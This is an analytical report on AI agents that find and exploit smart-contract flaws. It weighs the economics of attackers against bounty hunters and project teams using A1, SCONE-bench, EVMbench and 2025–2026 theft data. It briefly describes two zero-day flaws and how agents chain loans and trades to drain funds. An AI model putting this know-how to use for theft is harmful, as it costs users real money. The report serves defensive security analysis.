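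Safe Harbor applies only when an attack is under way or imminent, and rescuers must return the money within 72 hours. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* points out that anyone with time to build their own attack also has time to contact SEAL's emergency team. So a bounty hunter who uses A1 to find a dormant flaw in an unpatchable contract would seem to have no protection for a rescue until a thief finds the flaw too.

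Rescue rewards resemble bounties. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* recommends 10 percent, capped at $1 million, while Lido, a large Ethereum staking service, pays 10 percent up to $2 million. SEAL advises projects to set the cap no higher than their ordinary bounty, since otherwise somebody could profit by staging an attack and then "rescuing" the funds. So these agreements do little to raise b. They help mainly by giving the honest side a second chance after a theft has begun. The agreements also cover trading bots, which can copy a pending theft and get their own transaction in first, so the attacker's chance of keeping the money may fall below the one half the paper assumes.

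### Larger bounties and cheaper scanning

Gervais and Zhou write that attackers' and defenders' incentives will be equal only if bounties approach the full exploit value or defensive scanning becomes about ten times cheaper relative to offensive scanning.

Some people in the industry also want larger bounties. Nascent's *Security Budgets and The Bounty Flywheel* proposes that projects set aside 1 percent of their token supply each year for security, and argues for bounties that grow with the funds at risk. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, samczsun argues against larger bounties because the amount at risk grows with users' deposits while the project's security budget does not, so the money would usually be better spent on another audit. A bounty that grows with deposits also gives a researcher a reason to delay reporting a flaw until the project gets bigger.

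That last problem should be less serious if A1-like tools are widespread, because someone else could find the same flaw while a researcher waits. The budget problem remains, because a bounty equal to V costs a project as much as the theft it prevents. A theft also has other costs. Immunefi, which has a commercial interest in bounties, reports that the median hacked token lost 61 percent of its value over the following six months. This might justify paying more than 10 percent, but few projects could afford anything close to the full value.

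Cheaper scanning reduces the ratio only if it is cheaper for defenders alone. The ratio stays at ten if model prices fall for everyone, or if attackers can use the better detection that Gervais and Zhou also suggest. A model provider could offer vetted defenders a discount or earlier access. Project teams also know their own code, an advantage that doesn't depend on providers. For example, they know which contracts belong together, information that A1 had to be given in the sgETH case.

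### Project teams as defenders

The most important objection to the break-even argument is that bounty hunters don't represent defenders well. The formula covers only defenders who work for a bounty, but earlier in the paper Gervais and Zhou define defenders more broadly, to include people who pause a protocol to stop a theft.

A project team that finds a flaw in its own contract protects all of V. In a race with an attacker, its expected gain is ρV/2 − c, the same as the attacker's, so the tenfold gap disappears. If the team scans before launch, there is no race, and its threshold falls to c/ρ, or $3,000 with the paper's inputs, provided that a thief would otherwise have found the flaw. The team also spends only a few dollars on scanning because it checks only its own contracts, while an attacker has to pay for about a thousand scans to find one flaw.

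Zhou's advice that teams monitor their own contracts rests on the same point. He told The Register that teams and attackers both have the entire value at stake, and called it "a very strange assumption" that outsiders would act in good faith and settle for 10 percent. The paper also suggests offering A1 directly to project owners. Having teams check their own contracts is the best of the proposed remedies because it removes the gap without requiring anyone to pay more for a flaw.

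Users bear most of the loss from a theft, however, so preventing one may be worth less than the full V to the team. An abandoned contract can also hold money with no team left to scan it. Where there is a team, it must patch the flaws it finds, and the best score in *CyberChainBench* was only 23.4 percent for patching flaws, compared with 43.7 percent for exploiting them. Human attention may be an even tighter limit. zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditing tool, expects the main bottleneck to be checking and handling reports in time. It says that AI-generated junk and duplicates are filling bounty programs, and that closing a program for this reason is becoming normal.

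A clean scan also doesn't prove that a contract is safe. Even two o3-pro runs would miss about 36 percent of flaws like those in A1's tests. An attacker can scan the contract later with a better model, so a project team would have to keep scanning for as long as its contract holds money.

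## Reactions and later evidence on who gains

The first press report on A1, in The Register, presented it mainly as a way to make money and called AI-generated exploits "a promising business model, though not necessarily a legal one". Zhou told the reporter that A1 was "really close to a human hacker".

In online discussion of the article, some programmers pointed out that engineers could run such a tool on a contract before deploying it, a case the break-even model leaves out. Others replied that defenders struggle to get funding for such testing. Neither side had data on what scanning earns in practice. In December 2025, researchers supported by Anthropic provided some data when they ran a similar agent on thousands of live contracts in simulation and published the costs.

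### A larger test on past thefts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked through Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a research training program. They first built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and cited A1 as a similar effort. For each contract, an agent had an hour, a command line, Solidity testing tools, a program that finds trading routes, and a million ETH or BNB to spend. It succeeded if it finished with a gain of at least 0.1 ETH or BNB. Ten models had eight attempts at each contract, and at least one model succeeded on 207 of the 405, or 51 percent. The simulated thefts totaled $550.1 million.

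Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of the thefts that happened after their knowledge cutoffs, or 55.8 percent, worth up to $4.6 million. That rate is no lower than on the full set, so memory of published attacks probably doesn't explain most of the success. This evidence is firmer than A1's, which rested on five post-cutoff incidents.

Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits is too broad, because the benchmark leaves out stolen keys and social engineering and gives the agent a contract already known to be flawed. They also estimate that exploit revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the preceding year, but two contracts account for 92 percent of the money in the later cases. On one of these, GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked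 other pools and tokens with the same flaw. An exploit's complexity had no meaningful correlation with its revenue, which depended mostly on how much money the contract held.

### Two flaws in 2,849 live contracts

For the live scan, the researchers started from 9.4 million contracts deployed on BSC between April and October 2025. They kept standard tokens with public source code, trades in September and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. This left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. On 3 October 2025, they ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 once on each contract, on a simulated chain. Both agents found two zero-days, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each.

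These figures can replace the assumed inputs in the break-even formulas. Two finds in 2,849 scans is a rate of 0.07 percent, close to the paper's 0.1 percent. The rate counts only flaws the agent exploited, so it needs no further correction for failed runs. The average find was worth $1,847. The table shows what each kind of searcher would have needed to break even and what the whole scan would have earned on average (calculated for this report, assuming a 10 percent bounty and rivals who each win half the races).

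| Searcher | Break-even exploit value | Expected result of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with no rival | $1,738 | $218 profit |
| Attacker with one equal rival | $3,476 | $1,629 loss |
| Bounty hunter with no rival | $17,380 | $3,107 loss |
| Bounty hunter with one equal rival | $34,760 | $3,291 loss |

The attacker does have an advantage here, but the profit is small. A lone thief would have earned a return of about 6 percent on the model fees, and one competitor would have eliminated it. Including the $3 of overhead per scan that Gervais and Zhou use elsewhere in their paper would have raised the cost to about $12,000. The success rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from only two finds. A standard 95% interval puts the lone attacker's break-even value between about $480 and $14,400.

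There are reasons to expect better returns. Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters and spent most of their money on contracts where the agent found nothing. Returns also depend on timing, since one of the two flaws would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, enough to pay for the whole scan five times. Costs were also falling, as the tokens needed for a successful exploit dropped by about two thirds over four generations of Claude models, although that doesn't show how much cheaper it became to scan a contract with no flaw.

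The outcomes of the two flaws are better evidence about defenders than the totals are. The first flaw was in a token that pays its holders a share of each transaction. Its developers had forgotten to mark a function for estimating a user's rewards as read-only, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens. The researchers wrote to the developers using contact details in the source code but got no answer. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, an anonymous white hat independently recovered the funds and returned them to their owners.

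The second flaw was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator had not named anyone to receive its trading fees, any caller could claim them. The researchers found no way to reach the developer, and a thief took about $1,000 four days after the agent discovered the flaw. A larger bounty would not have protected the money, because the researchers already had a working exploit and a four-day lead but nobody to report it to.

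### Finding, fixing and exploiting

A project team has to find and fix the flaws in its code, but it doesn't need to exploit them. EVMbench, released by OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, scores finding, fixing and exploiting flaws separately. It draws on about 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. In detect mode, an agent reads the code and reports flaws. In patch mode, it has to remove a flaw without breaking anything else, and in exploit mode it has to drain funds on a local blockchain.

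The first results seemed to favour attackers. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports top scores of 72 percent for exploitation, 45.6 percent for detection and 41.5 percent for patching. GPT-5, released about six months before the model with the top exploit score, scored only 33.3 percent in exploit mode. According to OpenAI, agents do best when the goal is explicit, and in detect mode they sometimes stop after finding a single flaw. Stopping early is a bigger problem for a project team, which needs to find every flaw, than for a thief, who needs only one.

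However, the three scores are not directly comparable, because the exploit tasks cover only a selected subset of the flaws. The patching score is low mostly because the flaws are hard to find. In EVMbench's follow-up tests, GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2 percent of flaws once it was told which mechanism was broken.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, found the opposite pattern on new cases. (This is Yajin Zhou of the security firm BlockSec, not A1's Liyi Zhou.) They collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, by which time every model they tested had been trained. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it. But five agents each tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per case, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. If that held generally, AI would help defenders more than thieves, because a team can act on an accurate description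 while a thief needs working code.

The zero result probably doesn't hold generally. The agents in this test had to work out how to get the tokens an attack needed, and many failed to chain approvals, flash loans and trades. SCONE-bench gave its agents a large balance, market data and a tool for finding trades, and older models then succeeded on about half the cases. A1's reserves and trading library serve the same purpose. The zero therefore seems to reflect a lack of tools more than a lasting limit, and a serious thief would build them. Peng and colleagues also ran their tests in early March 2026, so the results don't cover later models.

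OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, noted that most of the contract flaws in EVMbench come from public contests in 2024 and 2025, so models may have read the answers in training. It also reviewed some of the most recent entries and judged that four flaws listed as serious could not be exploited. One entry describes cancelling the same order twice to get two refunds, but the contract erases the order's owner on the first cancellation and rejects the second. An agent that reported this flaw would still have scored a point for it.

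False alarms mainly burden defenders. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, argue that an attacker needs only one profitable flaw, while defenders must check every reported flaw by hand. The audit-contest platform Code4rena discourages AI-generated submissions for this reason. Neither EVMbench nor the test by Peng and colleagues subtracts points for false alarms, so their detection scores make agents look more useful to a project team than they are.

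Exploit generators can reduce this burden by testing each reported flaw. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces KASS, in which one agent plans an attack from a reported flaw, a second writes the code and a third tests it. If the code fails, the tester repairs it or sends the plan back. KASS produced working exploits for 94 percent of 104 benchmark contracts and 9 of 11 real ones. But an exploit that runs does not always prove the reported flaw. *PoCo*, the system that writes demonstrations for auditors, produced 50 exploits that ran, but only 32 correctly showed the reported flaw.

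### More thefts and less money

If cheap scanning were helping thieves more than defenders, thefts of the kind A1 can carry out should be increasing. The number of thefts has risen sharply. The table uses data from *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) by TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
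|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 83 | 207 |
| Total stolen | $2.3 billion | $972 million |
| Stolen by groups linked to North Korea | $1.7 billion | $643 million |
| Stolen by everyone else | $0.6 billion | $0.33 billion |

Code exploits made up 125 of the 207 hacks in 2026. Attacks on keys, credentials and other infrastructure were about 15 percent of incidents but took about 76 percent of the money. Most of that was the $577 million stolen from Drift Protocol and KelpDAO in two thefts in April. Subtracting the infrastructure attacks and a $24 million robbery by physical threat leaves at most about $210 million for code exploits. A1 does not attempt thefts that begin with a stolen key, so it could not have taken most of the money lost in this period.

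The median hack took $219,000, well above both of the paper's thresholds, so at the assumed incidence rate a bounty hunter could also have made money looking for flaws of that size. Either such flaws are much rarer than one contract in a thousand, or something other than scanning costs kept bounty hunters from reporting them before attackers exploited them.

Some other firms report different totals. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the auditor Quill Audits found only 87 hacks of DeFi projects in the same six months, with losses of $935.3 million. The security firm CertiK counted 344 incidents and more than $1.3 billion in losses. Immunefi's totals are identical to TRM's, which suggests shared data rather than independent confirmation. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Immunefi also sees the worst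 damage shifting from contract code to keys, infrastructure and privileged access.

zkSecurity writes that AI has not reduced total losses, but TRM's figures show them falling by more than half. That is not a victory for defenders either. TRM Labs attributes the drop to the absence of a theft as large as the biggest of 2025, and one such theft could reverse it.

### How much of this was AI?

TRM Labs attributes the extra incidents to there being more protocols, tokens and contracts to attack, and does not mention AI. In an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange LCX, CertiK investigator Natalie Newson said that "proving whether AI was used to find an exploit can be difficult." An exploit looks much the same on the chain whoever wrote it, so Newson looks for changes in behaviour, such as the large increase in attacks on old contracts and on contracts whose source code is not public.

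The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted at least $36.7 million stolen over six months from projects with unpublished source code and linked the surge in these thefts to AI, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Language models can read decompiled bytecode (code partly reconstructed from its compiled form) much faster than people can, so attackers can rank thousands of such contracts by likely yield. A1 cannot analyze these contracts because it needs public source code.

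The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* describes one case in which the sign of systematic scanning was a smaller exploit by the same attacker a few days earlier. An attacker using a fuzzer or an ordinary script could have done the same.

Claims about the largest thefts are similar. Huang and colleagues cite the security firm Halborn, which reported signs that the Balancer thief had used an AI assistant. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reports that TRM investigator Nick Carlsen thinks North Korean hackers may have used AI to choose targets and plan the April thefts. Even if Carlsen is right, those thefts would not be examples of a tool like A1 finding a flaw in contract code, because TRM classes them as infrastructure attacks.

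### Gains that leave no theft to count

Theft data is biased against defenders because successful attacks appear on a public ledger, while flaws that developers fix before launch usually leave no record outside the project. Evidence of defensive gains is therefore scattered, and much of it comes from firms that sell security services.

Peng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could detect the flaws behind 22 recent thefts. All or nearly all of the agents detected the flaw in six cases, including a multiplication that could overflow. The teams behind those six contracts could probably have caught the problem with a routine scan before launch. Every agent missed four other flaws, which involved interactions between contracts or trust in particular outside protocols. Peng and colleagues recommend agent scans as a first check and human auditors for the rest.

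AI-assisted review has also found flaws in code that few people can audit. zkSecurity reports finding real vulnerabilities in an encryption library from the internet company Cloudflare and in several specialized cryptographic systems. The firm's tools also missed flaws that its staff found later. The firm reasonably argues that these misses matter less than they seem to, because attackers can no longer use the flaws that were found early.

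White-hat hackers have rescued more than the small sums in the SCONE-bench scan. In 2026, zkSecurity recorded the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, which are used to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Both systems had the same kind of mistake in their initial setup, which the firm says a very simple prompt would detect. White hats exploited one system to move about $1.5 million to safety, and a thief took 5 ETH from the other.

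Of the ordinary bounty programs that have run on Immunefi for at least five years, 93.9 percent have paid for at least one confirmed critical flaw. Most of that period came before capable AI agents, so the figure can't show that AI helped. It does show that many finders chose to report a serious flaw for a fraction of its value. Searchers who cared only about profit would not be expected to do this for large flaws unless theft had other drawbacks.

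Model providers have begun to subsidize defenders. Alongside EVMbench, OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits to cyber defence. At the live scan's cost of $1.22 per run, that would pay for about eight million runs, although the credits are for all kinds of software.

zkSecurity considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the project has not changed, and advises teams to add each newly found type of flaw to an automated check that runs continuously. Old contracts are the obvious gap. In June 2026, attackers twice drained Aztec Connect, a system its makers had already retired, for about $2.2 million each time.

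A different approach is to make contracts harder for an agent to read. Huang and colleagues built DeLLMGuard, which keeps a project's source code public but spreads the running system over several addresses, so that an agent must first work out which code handles a user's call. In tests of three AI agents on 387 contracts with known flaws, it cut the share of attempts that correctly identified the cause from 23.5 to 6.6 percent. Much of the protection remained when the agents were told how the method worked. A project's own auditors receive a map of the addresses, but independent white hats do not, so the method also slows outsiders who might report a flaw.
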